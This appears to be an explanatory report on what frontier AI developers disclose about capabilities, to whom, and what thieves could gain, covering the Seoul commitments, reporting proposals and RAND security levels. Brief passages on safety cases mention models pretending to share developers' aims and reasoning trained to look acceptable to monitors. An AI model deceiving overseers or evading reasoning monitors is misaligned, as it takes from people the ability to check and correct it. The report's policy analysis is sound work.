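# Telling Regulators or the Public About Frontier AI Capabilities: Transparency, Theft and Central Stores of Forecasts

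## What counts as disclosing an AI capability, and why does the audience matter?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the first to learn what their systems can do. They train and test a system, and often use it in their own work for weeks or months, before deciding what to tell the world about it. Disclosing a capability means sharing some of that knowledge with people outside the company. A company can do this in a press release or in a confidential briefing to a single government office, and the system may exist already or still be planned. The audience matters because governments want the information so they can prepare and regulate, but thieves, hackers and competitors can use it too.

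### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Claude Mythos Preview was one in the spring of 2026. Its developer, the American company Anthropic, published a *System Card* (2026) on 7 April that reported a large jump in test scores over the company's previous best model. *Model weights* are the numbers set during a model's training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable computers, so a thief with Mythos Preview's weights could use it without Anthropic's permission.

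*Algorithmic secrets* are unpublished methods that let a developer build a better model, or the same model more cheaply. For example, people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before DeepMind published them, according to *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a spring 2026 post by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research. These laws describe how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more training data. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. A company might budget 10²⁷ FLOP for its next model.

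A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do now. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos Preview could, on its own, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. A *capability forecast* is a dated estimate, ideally with a probability, of what a future model will be able to do. Google made a loose forecast, without a probability, in 2025 when it said that its Gemini model might reach a critical level of cybersecurity risk in the "next few months", according to *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025) from the AI news site Transformer.

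*Internal deployment* is a company's own use of a model that it has not released. Anthropic's staff worked with an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Researchers define the term differently. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, count only systems that nobody outside the company can use. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that a company may also use a model it sells to the public for sensitive internal work, such as research towards that model's successor. They prefer to call models used only inside the company "unreleased models". The narrower sense matters more for disclosure, because outsiders can at least try out a model that is on sale.

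A company can also disclose a capability without naming it. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) points out that a training run's length, compute, dataset size and expected capability are roughly proportional, so an outsider can check any one against the others. If a company announces that a very large run will end in March, it has already disclosed something about how capable the model may be.

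### One fact, four audiences

For example, a company might expect a model due in six months to find serious software flaws without human help. Mythos Preview shows that a company could realistically know this.

A government that hears a forecast of a model's capabilities can act before the model exists. Its cyber agency can help the company protect the training run from spies and saboteurs, and its police can prepare for criminal use. Belfield says states used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's blog post, so they reacted late and, he fears, were liable to overreact. Governments can also require companies to answer further questions, and some laws already require companies to report.

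Independent experts (academics, and evaluators such as the non-profit METR) would spend the six months building tests and making time to run them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that evaluators who instead get a model shortly before its release fall back on public benchmarks and ready-made prompts, and their search for dangerous abilities can stay shallow. Experts can also contradict the company, which is useful when the "fact" is really a forecast and may be wrong. Some already have considerable access to companies' models. Charnock and colleagues point to a METR report from May 2026 for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR staff access to their most capable internal models.

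Belfield notes that rival developers who read the same sentence might change their own release plans to beat the date. Charnock and colleagues worry that if one company visibly shifts computing power towards its internal models, others will feel they have to follow. How much this matters is disputed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that he used to expect such announcements to make rivals race harder, but now thinks they will race about as hard as they can regardless. Belfield also writes that companies that pass commercial secrets privately to a few chosen competitors may have an antitrust problem, whereas telling the government or everybody should not cause one.

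The public is the largest and most varied audience. After a public disclosure, a hospital's IT department could replace old, unsupported software, and voters could ask what the government is doing. But criminals would also learn that a tool worth stealing will soon exist, roughly when, and that the software flaws they are keeping in reserve may be useful for only six more months.

A company that tells the public about an AI capability also tells its rivals and criminals. It can instead tell one official and hope the news stops there. It can also choose who hears first. In *AI Models Can Be Dangerous before Public Deployment* (2025), METR compares this to software security, where responsible disclosure of a newly found flaw does not mean announcing it immediately, and suggests the same may be true of AI capabilities.

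*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of a laboratory's release decision with one defender and one attacker, gives some formal support for putting defenders first. Under public release, both get the newest AI model at the same time. Under "pre-release", only the defender gets it and the attacker stays one generation behind, so the defender can start repairing before the attacker is ready. In the paper's calibration, this head start raises the defender's welfare from -13.22 to -9.47 and cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26. The gain comes from the defender's lead over the attacker, so giving both a stronger model does not produce it. These are simulated numbers in arbitrary units, and they concern access to a model, which gives the defender more to work with than a warning does. Still, a warning loses much of its value if the attacker gets it on the same day.

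Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview. Organisations that maintain important software could use the model, but only for defensive work. Government bodies were among the outside groups that tested it for dangerous abilities. Everyone else got a system card of more than 200 pages and no access. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026) helps explain why. The model had reportedly found "thousands" of high-severity flaws, 99 percent of them still unfixed, though Anthropic had not said how many it had validated. One, in the OpenBSD operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. A public list of the unfixed flaws would have shown attackers what to exploit, whereas the news that the model could find them was much less useful to attackers. Giving different recipients different amounts of detail about the same matter is called *differential disclosure*.

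### Commitment VII and its two exceptions

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). These eight voluntary commitments are the closest thing to an agreed rule on who should be told what about AI capabilities. Sixteen companies signed them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, and more organisations had joined by February 2025.

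In the copy of the text kept by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, Commitment VII commits companies to being publicly transparent about how they carry out the earlier commitments, such as assessing risks and setting thresholds for intolerable ones. They may withhold information if publishing it would "increase risk" or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still give "trusted actors", including their home governments, a more detailed account that includes what they cannot publish.

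The transparency promise in the Seoul commitments leaves companies a lot of room. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* described it as limited when the companies made it. The text names only the company to weigh the harms of disclosure against its benefits, and companies share information with trusted actors only "as appropriate". Trusted actors include a company's home government, meaning the government of the country where it has its headquarters, so a British regulator would have to qualify as some other kind of trusted actor with an American developer.

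The security exception protects outsiders from someone who uses published details to steal a model, get round its safeguards or attack a third party, while the commercial exception protects the company's advantage over its competitors. Belfield goes through eight kinds of information that a company could share before a training run, and for four of them (dates, compute, datasets and expected capability) the objection he records is commercial. Security is the main worry about sharing the measures that protect the weights, and it is also a concern for the location of the computing cluster and the monitoring of the run. He thinks that naming the outside evaluators would do little harm of either kind. Expected capability is the item closest to a capability forecast. Treating it as a commercial matter seems right for a general statement of how good the next model will be, but less so for a forecast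 about hacking, which a thief could use to decide what to steal.

Companies can blur the line between commercial secrets and dangerous information, and not always in bad faith. Algorithmic secrets are both, since a rival would profit from them and a hostile state could use them to build a dangerous model. Other claims of secrecy look more self-serving. Developers call their training data a trade secret, but Belfield mentions the allegation that disclosure would also expose copyrighted material and supply evidence for lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues add embarrassment as a motive, which Commitment VII does not accept as a reason to withhold information. A company whose safeguards did badly in a stress test can truthfully say that publishing the results would help attackers, even if it also wants to avoid embarrassment.

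It helps to ask who would be harmed if the information got out, and for how long. A release date loses its commercial value on the day of release, so Charnock and colleagues suggest giving regulators some facts about a model's origins immediately and giving the public the same facts after a short delay. Details of a software flaw stop being dangerous once users have installed the fix, but the theft of model weights can't be undone. In any case, both exceptions in Commitment VII limit what the public is told, and a company that invokes either should still talk to its government.

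### Models that nobody outside has seen

Outsiders can learn about a released model from customer complaints, independent tests and press reports as well as from the company's disclosures. Kwon and Casper stress that internal deployment produces none of this outside evidence, so regulators cannot find out for themselves which systems exist or what they can do. The versions that staff use may also be riskier than the ones on sale. For research, companies often keep "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and they may let internal systems read private code or launch training runs.

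METR adds that much of the danger exists before a model is released. Employees can misuse the model, it can pursue goals that nobody intended, and its weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. A company can withdraw a product from the market, but stopping training does not reduce the risk of theft. METR also concedes that secrecy offers some protection, because thieves are less likely to target a model they do not know exists. An honest report about an unreleased model gives up some of that protection, which a model already on sale has mostly lost anyway.

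Companies may keep more models internal. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for themselves, and only 20 percent expected public deployment. The group is small, but its reasoning is easy to follow, since a company with such a model can use it to pull further ahead.

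Kokotajlo estimated that the public announcement of a frontier capability currently comes roughly three to nine months after the capability first exists, though he said this typical gap was a guess and offered no data for it. The table gives some dates for comparison. The dates for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o1, come from Shlegeris, and those for Mythos Preview come from Anthropic. The last row ends with the first public release of a Mythos-class model, which Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*.

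| Model | Start | End | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) | Release | About 7 months |
| o1 | November 2023, by which time the project existed | Release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | System card, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| First public Mythos-class model | First internal use of Mythos Preview, 24 February 2026 | Release, 9 June 2026 | 105 days |

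The 42 days are well under Kokotajlo's three months, but the comparison somewhat understates Anthropic's delay. Kokotajlo counts from when the capability exists, and Anthropic saw early signs of very strong abilities while the model was still in training. The figure also covers only one model from one company. Shlegeris thinks the gap has shrunk because competition forces companies to release quickly, and he estimates that everything an insider knows, including about capabilities, is worth about two and a half months of foresight. That too is a guess, although the employees he asked gave a similar median. He expects the trend to reverse if one company gets far enough ahead that it no longer needs to hurry, and Kokotajlo likewise predicts longer secrecy for the most powerful systems. The present gap may therefore be a poor guide to the gap for those systems, which would matter most.

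Anthropic did not fully control the timing in the Mythos case either. Before the announcement, a data leak at the company exposed draft texts about the model, including the claim that it was far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos*. Officials and evaluators who receive such information early can make better decisions, but their copies can also leak, as Anthropic's did even though the company had the most reason to guard them. A single store of forecasts from several companies would put many such copies in one place.

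## What do regulators need to know?

A regulator could ask an AI company for almost anything, from the date a training run ends to the code that runs it. One way to narrow the request is to ask which government decision each item would change. Requesting an item that wouldn't change any decision gives the company extra work and creates another copy of the information that could leak.

A government's five most important decisions here are whether to prepare defences against cyber or biological attacks, schedule its own tests of a model, demand stronger safeguards, help a company with its security, and delay a release.

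Some striking facts are of little use by this test. Anthropic says AI systems wrote over 80 percent of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025 (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). A regulator can learn from this that the company is changing quickly, but has no agreed figure at which to demand more human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish such numbers but neither has proposed a value that would trigger a limit.

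### Who should receive what

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts information into three categories and proposes who should receive each. "Development and deployment" covers how a company builds its models, including the architecture, compute, data and training techniques of current and upcoming runs, and where people use them. Only the government would receive this information, because competitors could profit from it. "Risks and harms" covers safety test results, accidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous abilities. "Mitigations" covers safeguards, security standards and staff screening. Information in both of these categories would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own reports.

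For example, a company might find that its new model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It would report this to all three groups. Government security experts could then propose further tests, and other developers could check their own models for the same ability. The report would leave out the model's architecture and training methods.

The scheme protects commercial secrets more carefully than dangerous information. Under its appendices, only the government would receive a list of training datasets, but the government, rival companies and academics would all receive evidence that a model can identify the most hazardous and accessible pathogens, as well as descriptions of a company's encryption and access controls. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) would instead put details of access controls, monitoring and staff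 vetting in a confidential annex for the regulator, because a malicious employee could use them as a guide. That seems better for security details, since a government can help a company fix its defences without anyone else reading how they work. Kolt and colleagues do allow findings to be divided within government, so that a cyber agency receives cyber findings and a biosecurity agency receives biological ones.

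They also set four requirements for any government body that receives reports:

- *Information security*: it can protect highly sensitive material from theft and misuse.
- *Technical competence*: its staff can understand the material and draw conclusions from it.
- *Governance capacity*: it has the resources and legal authority to respond.
- *Independence*: it has reason to act systematically and impartially.

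Whether any item can pass the decision test depends largely on the regulator's competence and governance capacity. A forecast of a dangerous model can't delay a release if the office that reads it has no power to order a delay and no way to reach someone who does. Independence matters because a government can use the same information to favour particular companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that badly designed powers could let a government slow research at every company except the one it prefers.

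Kolt and colleagues ask for a lot of information, including the reward functions that steer a model's training. They argue that policymakers need a deep understanding of the technology, and mention that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act didn't address foundation models (large general-purpose models). But OpenAI had published the architecture and training recipe of its GPT-3 model in 2020, before the first of those drafts. The officials seem to have lacked attention or expertise more than secret information. A strict decision test undervalues general understanding, which helps officials write better rules later, but they don't need every company's reward functions to gain it.

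### Before a training run

Belfield's list of eight things to share before training does well on the decision test, because for most items he can name a public body that would use the information.

With the training run's start and end dates, an AI safety institute, a government body that tests models, can keep staff free for the weeks when the model will be ready, and cyber agencies can plan for when the company may need support. Expected compute shows whether the run will cross a legal threshold that brings extra scrutiny. If the training data include genetic sequences, a description of the data could lead officials to start work on biological defences sooner. Expected capability, which Belfield wants companies to state relative to their own risk thresholds, is useful for more decisions than anything else on the list. Officials can use it to prepare defences and decide which tests to run,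 and a forecast that the model will cross one of those thresholds gives them a reason to ask about safeguards early.

Regulators need to know how a developer plans to monitor a model during training, because training can produce surprises. If they find the plan weak, they can ask for a better one. Security services need to know where the computing cluster is so they can protect the site, and who owns it so they know whom to call. Belfield would add the cluster's main energy source, mostly to estimate emissions. A government may reasonably want this information, but it doesn't affect any of the five decisions.

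Information about security measures shows where a company needs help. Belfield notes that SL5, the highest security level defined by the research organisation RAND, would require much tighter access to hardware and software and more vetting of staff. He suggests telling the public only whether the company considers its security sufficient, and giving the government the actual level and the measures behind it. Finally, regulators need to know who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks. If officials learn before training that a company has hired no outside testers, or has left them too little time, they can still object in time to make a difference.

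As Belfield suggests, officials can also cross-check a company's dates, compute, dataset size and expected capability against one another. Suppose a company plans to train for 100 days on 100,000 chips, and each chip manages 40 percent of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. The run would then use:

100,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the company has declared only 10²⁶ FLOP, officials have reason to ask why. The company may plan to use most of the cluster for something else, or it may have left a stage of training out of its total. Officials also have reason to question a company that declares ten times the compute of its last model but expects no improvement.

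A mismatch is more informative than a match, because a dishonest company could adjust all its figures to agree. Honest figures may still disagree a little, since Belfield accepts that scaling laws are not an exact science. The method also suits a single large training run better than the way companies increasingly work. Charnock and colleagues note that using extra computing power when a model answers can raise its effective abilities far beyond what its training compute suggests. Internal models also change through many short-lived variants, with no clear start or end date. Delaney and colleagues therefore want companies to report within 14 days of a change that undermines their previous safety argument, with a quarterly report as a backstop.

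### A narrow request and a broad one

Governments could ask for much less than Belfield suggests. In 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone designed a voluntary pilot that covers only evaluation results and compute use, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. Companies would put both in a "training run report", with versions before, during and after training and again after release. Ideally they would inform the government at least a month before training starts and again a month before release.

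The British government had just secured promises of early access to models from three companies. The pilot's designers explain that this access could not replace the reports, because companies run some tests that officials lack the skill to run. Nobody can learn a model's compute from using it, and a report can arrive before the model is finished. A policy manager and two technical experts would read the reports and send recommendations to standards bodies, regulators and national security planners. Only a few trusted people would have access to the full reports.

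Evaluation results can bear on all five decisions, so this is a good place to start. But the pilot would not cover how a company contains a dangerous model or protects it from theft, apart from the precautions taken during the tests themselves. Officials could learn that a model is good at hacking and still not know whether to demand anything of the company. Companies might also stop running tests whose results they might regret. Mulani and Whittlestone recognise this risk, as do Kolt and colleagues. Both papers suggest some protection from legal liability, and Mulani and Whittlestone would also have the government give assurances about how it will use the results.

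The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, made a far broader proposal in 2026. Its subject is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. IFP lists five categories of useful information:

- general AI capabilities and the science behind them, such as how performance improves with more training
- abilities relevant to AI research, such as debugging code and choosing experiments
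- each company's own automation, including how often people review the AI's work and how far internal models are ahead of public ones
- risk management practices and incidents
- the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave

IFP wants companies to publish most of this voluntarily. It wants Congress to require transparency only about risk management, incidents and the behaviour documents, and to protect whistleblowers. Officials would learn more by working inside the companies. IFP recommends placing staff there from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. It also recommends giving CAISI 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, whereas the British pilot would have needed three people.

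Only some items on IFP's list clearly pass the decision test. If an internal model is well ahead of the public one at hacking, defenders have a reason to start work now. If people review few of the changes that AI systems make to a training pipeline, a regulator has a reason to demand more review. The list also includes the best way to split compute between different kinds of training, but knowing this would mainly help outside researchers forecast progress, which might eventually improve policy. IFP does recognize that information needs to be tied to decisions, and it also recommends that CAISI develop thresholds for unacceptable risk and plans for what should happen when a company crosses one. Until those exist, much of the data would inform debate more than action.

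*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and picks out four as promising for confidential reports to governments: how companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which an AI system subverts oversight, how companies distribute their compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital such as computing rather than to staff. The paper recommends reading the metrics together. For example, more AI involvement in high-stakes decisions is more worrying if the AI's work also contains more defects. The paper also suggests that governments might collect industry-wide totals. Totals would protect individual companies and could still warn governments that progress is speeding up, but they wouldn't show which company needs stronger safeguards.

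Charnock and colleagues also chose four priorities, aiming to keep costs to companies low. They would ask how a company's internal models differ from its public ones in relevant abilities, what safeguards it has in place, which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it plans to respond, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. The first answer helps a government prepare its defences, and the other three help it decide whether to demand better safeguards.

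### Does a government need algorithmic secrets?

None of these shorter lists includes a company's best training methods. Some people go further and argue that a government never needs algorithmic secrets. On this view, officials need test results and capability forecasts, which would do less damage than a training method if they leaked.

The decision test mostly supports this. A cyber agency that expects a model to find serious software flaws would protect the same systems however the model was made. A rate is enough even for officials who want to know whether AI progress is accelerating. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, suggest that companies report the pace of improvements in algorithmic efficiency. Delaney and colleagues describe a similar figure, the yearly percentage fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance.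 A company could report a 60 percent fall without explaining its methods.

However, a government may also have to judge a company's argument that its model is safe. Delaney and colleagues want companies to make a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, about whether a model has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. A company might argue that its model has little opportunity because a monitor reads the model's written reasoning and raises the alarm. This argument holds only if the written reasoning reliably reflects what the model is doing. Officials would need to know how much of the reasoning takes place in readable text and whether training has made it harder to monitor. A company may regard some of these facts about the model's design and training as secret.

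Delaney and colleagues report at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models "against" their written reasoning, which can teach a model to make its reasoning look acceptable. The incidents affected Claude Mythos Preview and two other models, and Anthropic said it was unsure how much one of the incidents had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. A regulator who was told only that a monitor was in place would not have known about this important weakness.

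This need for detail may grow. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that a model lacks the means to do harm to stop working as models improve, and arguments about motive to become the most important in the long run. Motive is harder to test from outside, because models sometimes pretend to share their developers' aims. How much detail regulators need also depends on the type of regulation. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that governments begin mainly with broad principles, partly because they think regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. An official can check a rule such as "run this test" against a list, but has to understand why the company's methods should work in order to judge whether a model is "safe".

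Efficiency gains raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a company predicts that its next model will be far more capable than its compute would normally allow, and attributes this to a new algorithm. Officials would have to decide whether to believe the forecast and whether to expect more such jumps. A one-time fix to wasteful code could produce the same gain this year as a method that keeps helping at larger scales, but next year's results could be very different. Someone would have to examine the algorithm, or at least the experiments that compare it with the old one.

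That person could do so at the company. IFP's plan to place CAISI staff inside companies would allow this, as would the independent auditors that Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest, with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as one model. Charnock and colleagues describe a partial precedent in AI, in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An inspector with similar access could tell the government whether a monitor works, and where it fails, without sending the underlying methods to a government office. The inspector would still remember some secrets, and the government would have to trust a conclusion that few other people could check. Even so, this seems better than either collecting every method or accepting every safety argument without inspection. Governments can leave algorithmic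 secrets out of the reports they store, so long as a competent outsider can see the ones that a safety argument or forecast depends on.

The table applies the decision test to the main items. The last column is a judgement about what would usually be enough, drawing on the less detailed substitutes that Charnock and colleagues suggest.

| Item | Decision served | Least detail that suffices |
|---|---|---|
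| Training and release dates | Scheduling tests; helping with security | Expected months, with notice of any change |
| Training compute | Scheduling tests; checking a forecast before acting on it | A rounded total in FLOP |
| Training data | Preparing biological defences | Approximate size, and whether the data include biological sequences |
| Expected capability | Preparing defences; scheduling tests; demanding safeguards | The risk thresholds the model may cross, with dates and probabilities |
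| Dangerous-capability test results | Preparing defences; demanding safeguards; delaying a release | The result and how hard the testers tried, with full methods for expert reviewers only |
| Gap between internal and public models | Preparing defences | The fields in which the internal model is well ahead, and roughly how far |
| Safeguards | Demanding stronger safeguards; delaying a release | What each safeguard should prevent, and how it did in stress tests |
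| Security measures | Helping with security | Security level and main weaknesses, with full details only for the agency that helps |
| Incidents and near misses | Demanding safeguards; helping with security | What happened, why, and whether the company has fixed the cause |
| Human oversight of AI research | Demanding more human review | Share of pipeline changes that experts review, and whether models run alone for minutes, hours or days |
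| Algorithmic efficiency | Preparing defences sooner | Yearly percentage fall in compute for the same performance |
| Training methods | Demanding safeguards or delaying a release when a safety argument depends on them | The specific facts the argument relies on, with inspection of the rest at the company |

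## What would a thief or hacker gain from each kind of information?

The information that regulators need ranges from almost useless to very valuable for a thief. Its value depends a lot on who the thief is. A state with its own AI laboratories could use a stolen training method to build better models, but a criminal gang could do little with it except sell it. The gang would probably prefer a way to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

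What a thief gains also depends on what the thief already knows or would have learned anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) call "counterfactual possession" in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Publishing something does little extra harm if attackers would have worked it out for themselves or learned it from one another. The people who gain most from a disclosure are in a "Goldilocks zone": skilled enough to use the information, but not skilled enough to have discovered it. This zone is different for each kind of information. A scientific insight is most useful to strong laboratories that nearly discovered it themselves, while model weights are most useful to people who could not afford to train the model.

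Shevlane and Dafoe reject one version of this argument that researchers sometimes make, namely that publishing is harmless because another group will soon publish the same thing. Every group could say this, and then everything would be published. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

### Ranking the information

The table lists the kinds of information from most to least useful to an attacker. The order is a judgement and would change somewhat depending on the thief.

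| Information | Who would want it most | What it would let them do | When it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | States, criminals, rivals | Run the model at once and retrain it without safeguards | When equally capable models are freely available |
| Algorithmic secrets | States and rivals with large computing clusters | Build better models, or the same ones for less | After weeks or years, depending on the secret |
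| Details of security measures | States and criminals planning a theft | Find the easiest route to weights or secrets | When the company changes its defences |
| Unfixed weaknesses in safeguards | Criminals | Get harmful help from a model they can already use | When the company fixes them |
| Evaluation results | States, criminals, rivals | Choose which model to steal, misuse or copy | When a better model appears |
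| Capability forecasts | States, rivals, traders | Time a theft, change a release plan or place a bet | On the forecast date, or when the company revises it |
| Release dates | Rivals, traders | Release a product first, or trade on the news | On the day of release |

Weights come first because a thief can use them immediately. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that whoever holds the weights can run and adapt the model without further research. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos system could write working attacks on previously unknown software flaws for less than $50 a run in the cheapest cases. Criminals might also publish stolen weights, so one theft could supply many attackers. The blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* gives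 the risk of publication as a reason to defend current models against criminals.

Most thieves would gain less from algorithmic secrets than from model weights, but a few would gain more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A thief who stole the method before publication would not have had a working model, but could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards.

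RAND's figures give a rough idea of the value. From 2012 to 2023, the compute that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Suppose a rival's methods are a year out of date, and it steals everything it has missed. A model that would have taken it 10²⁷ FLOP to train would now take:

10²⁷ ÷ 2^(12/8) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The rival would save almost two-thirds of its computing power. A single secret would normally save much less, and the rival would still need chips, data and good engineers.

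Secrets also take up far less data than model weights. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, compares stealing 1 kilobyte of important secrets a month with stealing 2 terabytes of weights. Dean describes the difference as about a million times, though these figures imply about two billion. An employee could memorise 1 kilobyte, which is roughly 170 words. Dean estimates that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company have fairly broad access to such secrets, and assumes that 0.5 percent of them, or five people, are leaking to a hostile state. That rate is loosely based on spies in the Manhattan Project. If the guess is roughly right, a hostile state may already have some of what a company would tell its regulator, though criminals and smaller rivals probably don't.

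Details of a company's security are valuable only because of what the security protects. A thief would care much more about the security around a model like Mythos Preview than around one that anybody can download. Some of these details become outdated quickly, since a company can replace software in days. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the isolated buildings needed for the highest protection to take years to plan and build, so a leaked description of one could stay useful for a long time.

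Unfixed weaknesses in safeguards are most useful to people who can't steal a model but can open an account. How much a disclosure helps them depends on how hard the weakness was to find. The blog post on safeguards disputes xAI's claim that its models refuse almost all harmful requests, because one model did not refuse direct questions about making a chemical weapon. The post acknowledges that xAI may have chosen narrow safeguards on purpose. The finding gave attackers little help, since anyone could have typed the same questions. Publishing a trick that took experts weeks to discover would help attackers more, so the experts should tell only the company until it has fixed the weakness. Companies already pay outsiders for such private reports through "bug bounties", and the Future of Life Institute credits Meta with one that covers catastrophic risks.

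An evaluation result normally shows that a model can do something without showing how. A state might use the result to decide which company to steal from. The prompts and tools that brought out the ability are more sensitive, because they would save an attacker work.

Traders need no technical skill to profit from a forecast or a release date, but they have to act before it becomes public. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion after its funding round in February 2026, and press reports then suggested that it would raise money that summer at around $900 billion. Many things could have contributed to the rise, but early news of what Mythos Preview could do would probably have been worth a lot to anyone able to buy shares in Anthropic or in a listed company that depended on it.

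### A forecast and the evidence behind it

Suppose a company tells its regulator there is a 70 percent chance that by spring it will have a model that can find serious software flaws. A thief who reads this learns which company to target and when.

A thief who stole a company's forecast of its AI capabilities could already have guessed much of it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months. Anyone can extend that trend by six months and expect capabilities to reach about 2.8 times their current level. The company's forecast adds a name, a firmer date and the confidence of people who have seen early results, which are useful to a thief but won't help the thief build anything.

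The evidence behind the forecast might help a rival. To justify its 70 percent, the company could attach a training curve, which is a graph of how a model's errors fall during training. A rival could use the curve to estimate how much the company gains from extra compute. If the company also attached small experiments comparing results with and without a new method, a rival would learn which methods work, how much each helps and which failed experiments it can skip. An attachment that also explained the methods would give the rival the algorithmic secrets themselves. It could use them in every later model, whereas the forecast would be useless to it after spring.

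A company can give competitors a research direction in a single sentence if it explains its forecast, as in "We expect this by spring because a new kind of training data fixed our last model's main weakness." An important secret that takes 170 words to describe would fit in the box on a form where a company explains its reasoning.

Even a bare forecast can reveal something to rivals. If a company expects far more than its compute would normally allow, they may conclude that it has found a better method. This matters most when an idea is easy to copy once people know it works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as a concept that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. For most forecasts the hint is fairly weak, and a regulator can weaken it further by collecting only a probability, a date and a broad category of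 capability. Officials who doubt the number can inspect the curves at the company's offices without taking copies.

### RAND's five security levels

A thief's chance of getting any of this information depends on the company's defences. The usual scale for rating those defences comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report defines each level by the kind of attacker a company could probably stop, so two companies can reach the same level in different ways.

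| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable hacker, several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months and up to $1 million, or an employee with less money but much better access |
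| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million and the support of a state |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the relevant attackers, but that someone could only "plausibly" claim this of a system at SL5, the top level.

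A company may have different levels of security for its weights and its secrets. It can keep weights on a few guarded servers and limit how fast data leave them. At 1 megabyte per second, copying 2 terabytes of weights would take 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. Copying a kilobyte of secrets would take a thousandth of a second, and a spy could memorize them instead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways of stealing secrets, many of which involve people rather than computers. They mainly recommend dividing secrets up so that few employees know all of them.

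The higher levels would change how researchers live and work. To protect secrets, SL3 requires monitoring for disloyal insiders and formal rules about who can read what. SL4 adds strict travel policies and allows remote work only from approved places. SL5 bans remote work on the most sensitive methods, and some staff might live on site. The 20 experts RAND consulted disagreed about how much of this is worthwhile. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the need for measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, but most from intelligence agencies considered them essential.

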